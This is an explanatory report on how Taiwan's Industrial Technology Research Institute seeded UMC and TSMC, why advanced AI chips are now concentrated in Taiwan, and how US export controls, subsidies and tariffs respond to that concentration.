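# How ITRI helped concentrate advanced chipmaking in Taiwan, and what this means for AI computing

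## What ITRI did to start Taiwan's chip industry

Taiwan's government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a non-profit laboratory in Hsinchu, in 1973 to do applied research for local industry. ITRI is best known for bringing computer chip manufacturing to Taiwan. United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) both grew out of it, and TSMC now makes most of the world's most advanced processors, including most of those that train and run artificial intelligence. When ITRI opened, Taiwan exported textiles and cheap electronics. Its chip business consisted of foreign-owned plants that assembled and tested imported parts, plus one small local maker of transistors.

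A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries many transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Manufacturers make chips in batches on thin silicon discs called wafers, in factories called fabs, and then cut the wafers into individual chips. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A bad wafer costs as much to process as a good one, so yield largely determines whether a fab makes money. A node is a generation of manufacturing process. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers named nodes after the size of the features on the chip, in microns (thousandths of a millimetre), and smaller meant more advanced, but today's node names are only labels. A foundry makes chips that other companies design, and a fabless company designs chips but owns no fab. Hardly any companies of either kind existed in 1973, because chip firms designed and made their own products.

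### A go-between for technology

ITRI's managers call it a "technology intermediary", and *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*, a detailed case study from the US National Academies, builds on that term. Unlike a basic-research laboratory, ITRI looked abroad for technology that Taiwanese firms could use, bought the rights, learned to run it on a pilot line and passed it to companies, often along with the engineers who had mastered it. Sun Yun-suan, the minister who founded ITRI, placed it under the Ministry of Economic Affairs rather than the science council so that the officials overseeing it would judge it by what industry gained.

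ITRI's help differed from a subsidy. The magazine Asterisk points out that a firm can take a subsidy and change nothing, whereas the blueprints of a fab are useless to a firm that does not build one. This fairly describes the licences and the training, but it fits TSMC less well, since TSMC got the use of an entire factory at a fraction of its cost.

ITRI began small, with three existing laboratories that Sun merged and 400 employees, ten of whom had doctorates. Asterisk puts its first budget at NT$210 million, while the National Academies chapter gives "$213 million" without specifying the currency. That figure must be in New Taiwan dollars, or roughly US$5 million, because Ding-Hua Hu, who directed ITRI's first chip project, recalled that the project's four-year budget of about US$12 million was a fairly large amount (interview for the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers*,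 2012). It would have been small for an institute with US$213 million a year. Sun also made ITRI a foundation. Robert Tsao, an early ITRI engineer who later ran UMC, said in his *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* interview (2011) that the purpose was to escape civil-service pay scales and attract better people.

### The plan and the RCA licence

In 1974 Sun chose to develop a chip industry. His main adviser was Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese-American engineer at the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). According to the usual story, seven men drew up the plan one morning in a Taipei breakfast shop, but Hu told the Computer History Museum that this is exaggerated. Expatriate engineers from firms such as IBM and Bell Labs had been returning for seminars every two years since 1965, the 1970 session had covered integrated circuits, and the seven men had known one another for years. Pan wrote the proposal at the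 Grand Hotel and recruited a committee of Chinese-American engineers to advise on it. In September 1974 ITRI opened a separate electronics centre to carry out the plan, later called the Electronics Research and Service Organization (ERSO).

Huang's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* recounts that some officials and expatriate engineers criticized the plan, arguing that the state should create good conditions for innovation and stay out of making and selling products. Pan's committee went ahead anyway, aiming for a complete manufacturing capability with a working factory at the end.

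ITRI sent its request for proposals to about 30 American companies. Fairchild wanted US$12 million in royalties. RCA first asked for US$7.5 million, then came down to about US$3 million after Pan had resigned from the company to avoid a conflict of interest. ITRI and RCA signed on 5 March 1976, according to Taiwan Today. Published costs vary because some cover only the licence and others cover the whole project. The $10 million that Asterisk gives for the deal was for the whole four-year programme, as the IT History Society's *Chintay Shih* describes it. Hu's figures are preferable because he held the budget. He put the total at NT$489 million, about US$12 million, of which RCA received a quarter.

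RCA was not a leading chipmaker, but it had long experience with CMOS, a type of circuit that uses little power, and Pan and his colleagues had chosen electronic watches as the first product. A watch chip needed only an old, proven 7.5-micron process (some accounts say 7), while advanced computers needed 3 microns and much cleaner factories. CMOS itself was a gamble. It had about a tenth of the market at the time, though its share later rose to about half, and Hu remembered sceptics with IBM backgrounds who said it could not be done. Hu settled on RCA because it was the only one of the seven remaining companies that would train ten circuit designers, and because it also offered hundreds of ready-made circuit designs at a very low price.

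More than 30 engineers went to the United States, 19 of them in the first group. One team studied design in New Jersey, another manufacturing in Ohio, a third quality checks in California and a fourth equipment in Florida. An RCA employee would show a trainee around as a "big brother" and then leave the night shift to the Taiwanese. Tsao spent his two months on production planning and brought back the full set of rules. Where RCA was weak, ITRI went to other companies. It got the technology for photomasks, the templates that carry a circuit's pattern onto the wafer, from IMR, a Californian firm. It also sent people to Hewlett-Packard to learn quality control.

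### The demonstration plant

The early plan was for a laboratory line that could run 500 wafers a week, enough to show that the engineers understood the process. Hu insisted on a factory instead, because he thought a technology was industrial only when someone could mass-produce with it at a competitive cost. The plant that opened in 1977 could run 4,000 three-inch wafers a week.

ITRI had to work around purchasing rules to build the plant. RCA would guarantee the yield only if ITRI bought the same machines RCA used, but Taiwanese law required open bidding for any large purchase. Tsao told the Computer History Museum that he went to the National Audit Office every week to plead for an exemption, failed, and finally bought the machines through a government trading office in New York. He was then under investigation for almost a year.

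RCA had guaranteed a yield of 17%, but the plant reached 70 to 80%, according to the National Academies chapter. Asterisk gives 70% within six months, compared with 50% in RCA's own factories. By 1978 Taiwan was making over a million chips a year, mostly for watches. Tsao was unimpressed by the comparison with RCA. He said that ITRI had newer equipment, the target was low, and the team included people with Princeton doctorates whose talents were almost wasted on a production line. The yield is therefore good evidence that ITRI's staff could run a mature process very well, but little evidence of whether they could develop the next one. Money was short, and at one point the staff took a temporary pay cut of 20%. The first order came through a colleague's old classmate in Hong Kong.

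### UMC

Taiwanese companies would not invest in chips, even with a working plant to look at. The government therefore created UMC in 1980 and took 44% of the shares. ITRI supplied 31 people, helped design the first fab and found the first customer, a watchmaker.

Sources disagree on whether UMC also got the demonstration plant. Asterisk writes that ITRI gave it to the new company. Tsao says that ITRI kept the plant, which went on competing with UMC for orders, and that UMC had to give the government 15% of its stock in payment for technology. Huang, a historian of the industry, also writes that only part of the plant's team moved to UMC, and reports that UMC complained about the competition. According to the National Academies chapter, a good deal of ERSO's equipment went to UMC, but ITRI evidently kept the plant itself, since its remaining engineers were still leaving for private firms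 in 1988.

UMC lost money in 1982 but got lucky in 1983, when Taiwan's telephone exports jumped from 4 million sets to 24 million, because it made the dialling chip. The boom collapsed later that year, leaving the fab idle for nearly half a year. Tsao concluded that relying on a few products of its own left a fab dangerously exposed, and that making chips for many designers would be safer.

### Morris Chang and TSMC

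By then other people in Taiwan needed such a fab. Engineers returning from the United States had set up small design companies in Hsinchu, which depended on whatever spare capacity larger chipmakers would sell them. They could not afford to build their own fabs. The cost of a fab had risen from under US$10 million in the 1970s to about US$100 million by the time TSMC was founded, which the Chip History Center judges was more than venture capital could fund. Meanwhile, ITRI had started a programme in very-large-scale integration (VLSI), meaning chips with more than 100,000 transistors, and was planning a second, much larger plant.

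Morris Chang, who had run Texas Instruments' semiconductor business, became ITRI's president in 1985. Within weeks K. T. Li, the minister who steered technology policy, gave him about four days to plan a new chip company. In SEMI's *Oral History Interview*, Chang describes reaching his plan by elimination. Taiwan was weak in research, circuit design, sales and patents, and its one possible strength was manufacturing wafers. A company that did only that, a "pure-play" foundry, could do without most of what Taiwan lacked. Weakness in patents also mattered less for a foundry, because patent suits at the time mostly concerned circuit designs.

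The problem was finding customers for a foundry. Established chipmakers would send it only their overflow or products that lost them money, and there were almost no fabless companies. Chang had known many designers in America who wanted to start a business but could not afford a fab. He hoped a foundry would let them start one without owning a fab, and he admits this was only a hope.

Chang was not the first to think of a dedicated foundry. Carver Mead of Caltech had argued that chip design could be separated from manufacturing, and he lectured at ITRI in 1980. Tsao claims that he proposed a dedicated foundry in 1984 and that Chang, then in New York, wrote to Li calling it unworkable. Tsao competed with TSMC for decades, so he is not a neutral witness. But Chintay Shih, a later president of ITRI, also credited the idea to "everybody's brainstorming".

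Chang invited more than a dozen chip companies to invest, but only the Dutch electronics firm Philips agreed. Philips first asked for half the company in return for its technology. According to Huang, ITRI's negotiators got Philips to accept less by showing that the VLSI programme had already mastered some of what it was offering, and Philips settled for a 27.5% stake, which it paid for in cash.

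Sources disagree about the state's share of TSMC's starting capital, but the best-supported figure is about 48%. James's *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane* gives the fullest breakdown of the US$48 million, with 48.3% from the cabinet's Development Fund, 27.5% from Philips and the rest from Taiwanese companies that the government had pressured to invest. The National Academies chapter puts the state's share at 40%, but its figures add up to only about 86%. Nenni's *A Brief History of TSMC* (2012) gives a much lower figure of 21%, but a later post on the same site, SemiWiki, gives 48%.

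TSMC opened in 1987 inside ITRI's new plant, using ITRI's 2- and 3.5-micron processes and about 130 of its staff. Tsao says the plant cost US$100 million and took five years' work, and that TSMC rented it for US$2 million, while a further US$7 million went back from ITRI to TSMC. These figures come from a rival, though James confirms the lease. Philips contributed process licences, steady orders and the protection of its patent agreements. TSMC still lost money in 1987 and 1990. It began to grow in 1991, when fabless companies started to multiply.

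### Where the people went

ITRI treated losing staff as part of its job. Asterisk reports that it aimed for 15% turnover a year, but the National Academies chapter puts the actual average at about 10%, with some divisions well above that. By 2008, about 13,000 people had left for industry. About 85% of those who left ITRI joined Taiwanese firms. About 400 graduates a year worked at ITRI for four years instead of doing active military duty, which kept up its supply of staff.

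Many people who left ITRI went to work nearby in Hsinchu Science Park. The government opened the park around 1980, next to ITRI and two technical universities, in deliberate imitation of Silicon Valley. Companies there got cheap loans and tax relief, and engineers returning to Taiwan got good housing and a bilingual school for their children. ITRI ran training courses for the park's firms and duplicated their photomasks, a service that became a separate company in 1988. By the late 1990s, according to Asterisk, about 40% of managers in the park's firms had worked at ITRI.

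That number doesn't distinguish what ITRI taught engineers from what they would have learned anyway. Taiwan's engineers passed through a handful of institutions on their way to the top. In 2012, 65% of the park's chief executives and general managers were graduates of National Chiao Tung University, which is next to the park. Tsao would give more of the credit to money. He argues that ITRI's salaries never drew enough people home, but that bonuses paid in company shares, a practice that began at UMC in 1985, did.

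### The quarrel of the 1990s

In 1990 ITRI launched a "submicron" project to develop 0.35-micron chips. UMC's chairman objected that the state was subsidising new competitors, an argument that an article in Asterisk calls ironic because UMC was itself an ITRI spin-off. But ITRI had previously competed with UMC for orders and then set up TSMC in a nearly free factory. Firms also said that their own research had overtaken ITRI's. That claim was at least premature, since TSMC was still producing at 0.6 microns in 1994, well behind the project's target.

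ITRI still lost the argument. Asterisk dates the defeat to 1993, when the Ministry of Economic Affairs cancelled the annual budget that ITRI's founding terms had guaranteed. The National Academies chapter dates it to 1994, when the legislature halved ITRI's budget over complaints that public money was going to mature industries. These appear to be separate decisions, so both dates may well be right. A later deep-submicron project had only about US$80 million over five years, as Semiconductor Digest reported, which was less than one leading fab cost in 1987.

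ITRI still works on chips. In February 2026 the ministry broke ground on a new ITRI research base with pilot lines for advanced processes, sensors and packaging. The Taipei Times (2026) reports a cost of NT$3.772 billion. That is about US$120 million, which is close to what Tsao says ITRI spent on TSMC's first plant four decades ago, before adjusting for inflation.

### How much did ITRI cause?

The case for ITRI rests on how little private firms did without it. Wang (2003), in *Technology Transfer in Taiwan's Semiconductor Industry, 1974-1983*, finds that Taiwanese companies in 1974 were mostly assemblers and too small to import chip technology themselves. Two that tried to make their own components, Fine Products Microelectronics and Taiwan Microdevices, failed, although Hu later hired some of their people. Investors were reluctant in 1980, even though a working plant already existed, and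 again in 1986, when the government had to pressure them. Someone might still have started the industry later without ITRI, since the designers who came home in the 1980s badly wanted a fab and a foreign company might in time have built them one. But it is very hard to imagine the industry starting in the 1970s without the state.

It is much harder to credit ITRI with the industry's later strength. Wang writes that by the time ITRI had passed RCA's process on to UMC, the big American and Japanese firms had reached 1.5 microns, and UMC could not compete with them. Chang recalled for SEMI that RCA's technology was one generation behind when ITRI licensed it, and that by 1987, after twelve years of public research, ITRI was two and a half generations behind because a laboratory without real sales could not keep pace with Intel or Texas Instruments. ITRI's method also failed in flat-panel displays,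 where a 1993 alliance broke up because its members could not agree on a technology.

A company that inherited ITRI's lagging technology and tried to sell its own advanced chips against Intel would probably have failed. A foundry could survive for a few years by making older designs and taking work other firms didn't want while it caught up. TSMC did this long before it took the technical lead. Chang, ITRI's president, decided to build a foundry after a few days' thought, and he drew more on his thirty years in the American chip industry than on the institute's laboratory work.

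## Why the most advanced chips, including AI chips, are made in Taiwan

TSMC closed most of the gap with the leading chipmakers during the 1990s. According to James, its processes shrank from 1.5 microns in 1988 to 0.18 microns in 2000. TSMC's sales grew by about 50% a year from 1992, and it has since overtaken every other contract chipmaker. Taiwan makes nearly all of a few important kinds of chips, but only a modest share of all chips. Because of TSMC's lead, many writers mistakenly credit Taiwan with most of the world's chips.

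### Four ways to measure concentration

Taiwan had about 21% of the world's capacity for making chips of every kind, including memory and the simple parts that manage power in cars and appliances, according to a 2023 estimate by the US International Trade Commission cited in Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield*. In September 2025, according to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, China led in power chips, analog chips and older logic chips (chips that compute), while Korea led in mass-market memory. A newer figure of 23% for Taiwan covers only foundry capacity, so it doesn't update the 21%. It appears in Silicon Semiconductor's *Semiconductor foundry landscape to transform by 2030*, which also puts Taiwan's share of wafer demand at 4%. American companies account for 57% of that demand, but the US has only about 10% of foundry capacity.

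Taiwan's share of foundry revenue is much higher, because that measure leaves out memory makers and other companies that make their own chips. TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9%. UMC and two smaller foundries bring Taiwan's total to about 78%, in line with the share given in Tung's *Taiwan at the Core* (2026). TSMC's share is smaller under broader definitions of the market. Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* puts it at 68% of the open foundry market in 2025 but only about 32% of all chip manufacturing. Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) forecasts 44% for 2026, using a definition that also includes companies that make their own non-memory chips.

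The claim that Taiwan makes 60% of the world's chips probably began as an estimate of its share of the foundry market. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs a Success* puts Taiwan's share of "semiconductor output" at more than 60%, nearly three times the Trade Commission's figure. That is far too high for all chips and now too low for foundry revenue.

The 90% figure for Taiwan's share covers only leading-edge logic chips, meaning those made on the newest nodes in volume production. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) uses the figure for the most advanced logic, and the Trade Commission put Taiwan's share of logic below 10 nanometres at 92%. However, Bureau français de Taïwan (2025) gives 69% for the same class in 2022 and a forecast of 47% for 2032. With a looser cutoff of 20 nanometres, the OECD counts 1.55 million wafers a month in Taiwan, 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million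 in China, so Taiwan's share is at most 56%.

All these shares are rough estimates. The OECD warns that one of its main databases lists only one node per fab, often the most advanced, which overstates capacity at the newest nodes. *Three Misconceptions About the $402B Semiconductor Foundry Industry* (Cambou, 2026) argues that inconsistent definitions of "advanced" often hide how far ahead TSMC is. A share of about 90% is believable for the newest chips that outside customers can order in volume, but doubtful for all chips below 10 nanometres.

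TSMC's share of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, has to be worked out from production estimates. The research group Epoch AI measures chips' computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022. It expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei, China's leading designer, to produce 880,000. Nvidia relies on TSMC, so TSMC would make about 96% of the two companies' combined computing power. This figure leaves out other chip designers, but adding AMD and Broadcom, which also use TSMC, would hardly lower it. According to SemiAnalysis, more than 90% of TSMC's capacity is in Taiwan.

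### Why so few companies remain

Entering advanced chipmaking has become far more expensive. EEJournal (2010) put the cost at US$5 billion, and Yole Group now says a leading-edge fab can cost more than US$30 billion, roughly 300 times as much as when TSMC opened. Much of the increase comes from machinery. Below 22 nanometres, manufacturers had to replace flat transistors with raised ones, which take more steps to make. At 5 nanometres and below, they also need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print patterns with light of a very short wavelength.

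A manufacturer spends most of that money before it sells the first chip. A half-empty fab loses value as quickly as a full one, so the manufacturer needs enough orders to keep it busy, EmbeddedRelated explains. Very few firms sell enough chips of their own to do this. A foundry can combine orders from many chip designers, but only if it attracts enough of them. The world's foundries ran at 73% of capacity in 2025, according to Yole Group, whereas TrendForce found TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5/4-nanometre lines fully booked in mid-2026.

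Volume also improves yield. Engineers reduce defects by tracing faults on finished wafers, and a fab that runs more wafers finds them sooner. This matters most for large chips. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so the chance that a chip has none drops exponentially with its area. Suppose a process leaves 0.1 defects per square centimetre. About 90% of chips with an area of one square centimetre, roughly the size of a phone processor, would be free of defects, compared with 43% of chips of 8.5 square centimetres, about the largest that a lithography machine can print. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the shares would fall to 74% and 8%. Designers can save some flawed chips by switching off the damaged part, but makers of big AI chips still gain far more from a process with few defects than makers of phone chips do.

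Huawei's 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, had two pieces of logic silicon, called dies, of about 665 square millimetres each. TSMC reportedly made many of these dies. For the Ascend 950, which relies much more on the Chinese foundry SMIC, Huawei reduced the die size to about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

Customers also have to trust a foundry with their designs, and TSMC, unlike Samsung and Intel, does not sell processors of its own. Liu lists accumulated trust among the reasons Taiwan's position is hard to copy, along with the cost of fabs and unwritten know-how. It is hard to tell how much trust matters by itself, because customers who avoid a competitor's fab may be doing so to get better yields.

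Recent events suggest that having the technology is not enough. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Both chips were the companies' own processors. TSMC's 2-nanometre line first earned revenue in the second quarter and supplied 8% of the company's wafer revenue in the third, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. That is roughly US$3 billion, about what Samsung's entire foundry business earned in the previous quarter.

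Rivals' failures also helped TSMC. GlobalFoundries, AMD's former manufacturing arm, gave up its 7-nanometre programme in 2018, and AMD moved its best processors to TSMC. The finest process GlobalFoundries lists is 12 nanometres. Intel had led the industry for decades but was years late with its 10-nanometre process, and TSMC took the lead with its 7-nanometre chips. Samsung kept competing, but Borecraft's *The three foundries (Intel, Samsung, TSMC) aren’t running the same race anymore* describes it as still working to fix its yields in 2026.

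The orders that rivals lost gave TSMC more wafers to learn from and more profit to invest. Its gross margin reached 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. According to Zeng, it has raised wafer prices by more than 5%. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company is increasingly open about using its bargaining power.

TSMC kept its fabs in Taiwan because its engineers and suppliers were there. The Stimson Center counts more than 300 Taiwanese companies covering every stage from chip design to testing, and 87% of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan.

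### UMC had the same parent

ITRI's help was not enough to produce a world leader. UMC had that help too and started seven years before TSMC, but in the second quarter of 2026 it had 3.9% of foundry revenue, and TSMC sold about 18 times as much. UMC stopped developing finer processes at around 14 nanometres. It still has a sound business in older chips, where revenue rose 12.7% that quarter despite heavy Chinese overproduction.

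The comparison is not entirely fair to UMC, since TSMC began with a better plant and had backing from Philips. UMC also sold its own chips until it became a pure foundry in 1995, so for TSMC's first eight years, UMC was a potential competitor to the chip designers it would later want as customers. By 1995, TSMC was growing quickly and had more customers. ITRI was not involved in the investments over the following decades that put TSMC ahead of Intel.

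### Building an Nvidia accelerator

Nvidia designs its current Rubin accelerator in the United States, largely with American design software. TSMC makes the accelerator's logic dies in Taiwan on a process called N3P, which fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. N3P requires EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Another company would need years to replace ASML, so the Netherlands is as much a chokepoint as Taiwan.

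The fabs also need materials from elsewhere. Chinese companies supply almost all gallium and germanium, and China's germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium until the war in Iran halted Qatari production in 2026. TSMC still had record earnings in 2026, which suggests that fabs can work around these serious shortages for a while.

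An accelerator's logic needs fast access to data, which it gets from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most HBM, and the American firm Micron is the third maker. A long interruption to Korean supply would therefore stop production of most accelerators even if TSMC's fabs were running normally.

Joining the memory to the logic is a separate manufacturing step, called advanced packaging. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the dies sit side by side on an interposer, a layer usually made of silicon. It has thousands of very fine copper connections, far more than an ordinary circuit board can carry. Packaging also gets around the limit on the size of a single die, which is the largest area that can be printed at once. Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks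 of memory. TSMC plans packages 5.5 times the largest printable area in 2026 and 14 times that area in 2028.

CoWoS packaging capacity is scarce. TSMC is aiming for 125,000 wafers a month, compared with 165,000 for its 3-nanometre process. TrendForce's *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report* lists Intel's EMIB-T and packaging on large panels as emerging alternatives, so TSMC's packaging may become easier to replace than its wafers. For now, a customer that uses TSMC for both is tied to it at both steps. The OECD notes that building a design around one foundry's process and packaging makes switching harder, because the same design will not work on another foundry's nominally similar node.

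Finally, manufacturers mount the finished units on boards and build them into servers. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 units. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this work, but they also have plants in Mexico and the United States, and this step is the easiest to move.

### What an interruption would do

EEJournal asked as early as 2010 how an earthquake, trade embargo or military action would affect foundry customers, since three of the four largest foundries were in Taiwan or China. Liu cites studies estimating that a major disruption of Taiwanese production would raise US logic-chip prices by more than 50%. That estimate depends heavily on how long the outage lasts and how much stock buyers hold, and Liu specifies neither. The estimate also covers logic chips in general, many of which other countries make, so the effect on AI accelerators would probably be much worse.

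Based on Epoch AI's production figures, Nvidia's output in 2026 averages about 1.9 million H100-equivalents a month. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million. If TSMC's production stopped, the world would lose new computing power equal to about 1.7 such data centres every month. This assumes that Nvidia has no finished stock, that no other manufacturer replaces the lost output and that TSMC's fab in Arizona contributes little.

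If chip production in Taiwan stopped, AI services could keep running on existing accelerators but could not expand, and developers would have to divide a fixed supply between serving users and training new models. Samsung and Intel could manufacture some of the designs, but adapting a chip to another process and raising its yield would probably take well over a year. An outage of a few weeks would be expensive but bearable, while a year-long one would remove most of the growth in computing power that AI companies are planning on.

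### Export controls and China's compute gap

The United States has already cut China off from TSMC's best processes. TSMC's fabs depend on American machines and software, and the United States uses this dependence to regulate chips made abroad. Since 2020, foreign manufacturers have needed a US licence to make chips for Huawei with American technology, and later rules cover advanced AI chips for China more broadly. TSMC has to comply or risk losing equipment it cannot replace. Separate controls keep EUV machines out of China, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC cannot simply copy TSMC's methods. SMIC's best mass-production process has about half the transistor density of TSMC's N3P.

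The export controls have not fully cut Huawei off from foreign chip parts. A teardown of its Ascend 910C found TSMC logic dies and Korean memory, and Epoch AI writes that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of both in 2024 and 2025. It expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. Even with these parts, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

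A shortage of memory currently limits Huawei's output more than a shortage of logic chips does. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of HBM in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Cutting China off from Taiwan's fabs would therefore have achieved much less if China had still been able to buy Korean memory freely.

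Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that the site, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units on its buildings in satellite images, estimated how much power the computers inside could draw, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably installed. Their estimate is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, an American data center, and the top of the range is about an eighth. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, but Cottier and Bye found none close to Colossus 2.

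They estimate that most of the chips at Horinger are 910Cs, so one of China's largest AI data centres probably runs largely on silicon from Taiwan. Its successors will have to use silicon from SMIC.

Besides using domestic chips, Chinese companies rent foreign computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts this at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which is more than Huawei will produce this year. It projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but that depends on foreign data centres remaining open to Chinese companies. Direct sales would help China even more. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

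*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's plentiful electricity could help narrow its gap with the US. It lets Huawei run larger numbers of less efficient chips, but only if Huawei can get them. The gap between the two countries' AI models is much smaller than the gap in chip production. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag of China's models at up to nine months.

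## US efforts to bring advanced chipmaking home

Export controls limit what China can get from Taiwan's fabs, but they don't reduce US dependence on them. Washington has tried to reduce that dependence since 2020, at first mainly with subsidies and then with tariffs. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* gives the usual justification, which is that the US share of global wafer production fell from 37% in 1990 to less than 10% in 2024.

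Politicians use "reshoring," which means moving production back to a country that once had it, to describe three aims. The most modest is a secure minimum supply, enough to keep weapons, communications and other essential systems running if shipments from Taiwan stop. The second is a large share of world output. The most ambitious is independence from Taiwan, which would require American plants to keep running and improving without Taiwanese engineers, research or packaging. One good fab might provide the minimum supply, but even ten TSMC fabs in Arizona would not make the United States independent, because TSMC develops its new processes in Hsinchu.

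### The CHIPS Act

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022. It provided $39 billion to build and modernize chip plants, mostly as grants, and allowed the Commerce Department to lend or guarantee up to $75 billion. Chipmakers could also claim a 25% tax credit on spending on plants and equipment. The department paid the grants in instalments as companies met construction and production milestones. For ten years, recipients could not substantially expand advanced production in China, and companies with large grants had to share some of any unexpectedly high profits with the government.

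In 2024, TSMC and the department announced up to $6.6 billion in proposed grants, and TSMC added a third Arizona fab to its plans, according to a headline in Design & Reuse's *TSMC Announces Updates for TSMC Arizona*. The final award that November included up to $5 billion in loans. The grants equaled about 10% of the $65 billion TSMC then planned to spend. The tax credit was potentially worth more, since 25% of $65 billion is about $16 billion, though not all of that spending qualifies.

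Apple World Today's *TSMC breaks ground on a third chip fabrication facility in Arizona* notes that President Trump opposes the Act. In 2025 he asked Congress to repeal it, but that summer Congress instead raised the tax credit to 35% for plants whose construction starts by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab four weeks before that deadline.

The Act did the most to secure a minimum supply of chips, because it helped pay for the TSMC fab that now runs in Phoenix. Its $39 billion was far too little to buy a large share of world output, since a single leading-edge fab costs more than $30 billion. The grants to Intel were better suited to gaining independence from foreign chipmakers, since Intel is the only American company that develops leading-edge logic processes. In August 2025 the Trump administration used the grant money Intel had not yet received to pay part of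 the price of a government stake of about 10% in the company.

### Tariffs as a lever

In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called for a "50-50 split" in chip production between Taiwan and the United States, as techovedas' *TSMC Accelerates Arizona Fab to 2027* reports. Taiwan's chief negotiator, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, said within days that her team had never discussed such a split and would not agree to one.

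The administration was already investigating chip imports under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Trump used the law for chips in January 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026). The resulting 25% tariff covers a narrow range of advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Supply Chain Dive lists exemptions for chips imported for American data centres, for research and for several other uses.

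With those exemptions, the tariff hardly touches AI computing. Hsiao (2026) calculates in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the United States imported US$143.2 billion of processing units almost free of the tariff in the first half of 2026. At the full 25%, importers would have owed about US$36 billion, more than five times TSMC's CHIPS Act grants. A review that could have ended the data-centre exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In September Lutnick said that a broad chip tariff was coming and that companies committed to American production would be exempt (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*), but the new tariff had not arrived by late November.

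### The January 2026 agreement

Under a memorandum the United States and Taiwan signed on 15 January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government is to provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment. In return, the United States agreed to lower its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to a maximum of 15%, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

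Some reports misleadingly add the two sums to get $500 billion. The Taiwanese government may end up spending only a small part of the second $250 billion, because a guarantee is a promise to cover a company's loan only if the company cannot repay it. The companies' part has no deadline. Cheng said the companies would decide when to invest, Focus Taiwan reports. Lutnick also counted the $100 billion that TSMC had pledged in 2025 towards the total, although his department described the investments as new.

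Under the agreement, a Taiwanese company building a fab in the United States may import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying future Section 232 chip tariffs. Once the fab is finished, the allowance drops to 1.5 times its capacity. For a fab designed to produce 20,000 wafers a month, the company could import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction. Afterwards it could import 30,000 and make 20,000 in the United States, so its duty-free supply would still be 50,000, but 40% of it would be American-made.

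That happens to match the administration's target, which, according to the Stimson Center, is for domestic production to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. Others have interpreted the 40% differently. Taiwan called moving 40% of its chip capacity "impossible", while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took the figure to mean 40% of newly added production (Tom's Hardware's *Ongoing trade war has TSMC and Taiwan stuck*). Of the three interpretations, only moving existing capacity would mean closing or stripping fabs in Taiwan.

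Taiwan's legislature has not ratified the agreement. The two governments signed a fuller trade agreement in February, which Taiwan must submit to its legislature before it takes effect, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Opposition parties hold the legislative majority and complain that the government negotiated under threat of tariffs, told them too little, and got only the 15% rate that other countries got without giving up so valuable an industry. The duty-free chip allowance is the obvious answer to the last complaint, but its value depends on a broad chip tariff that the US has not yet imposed.

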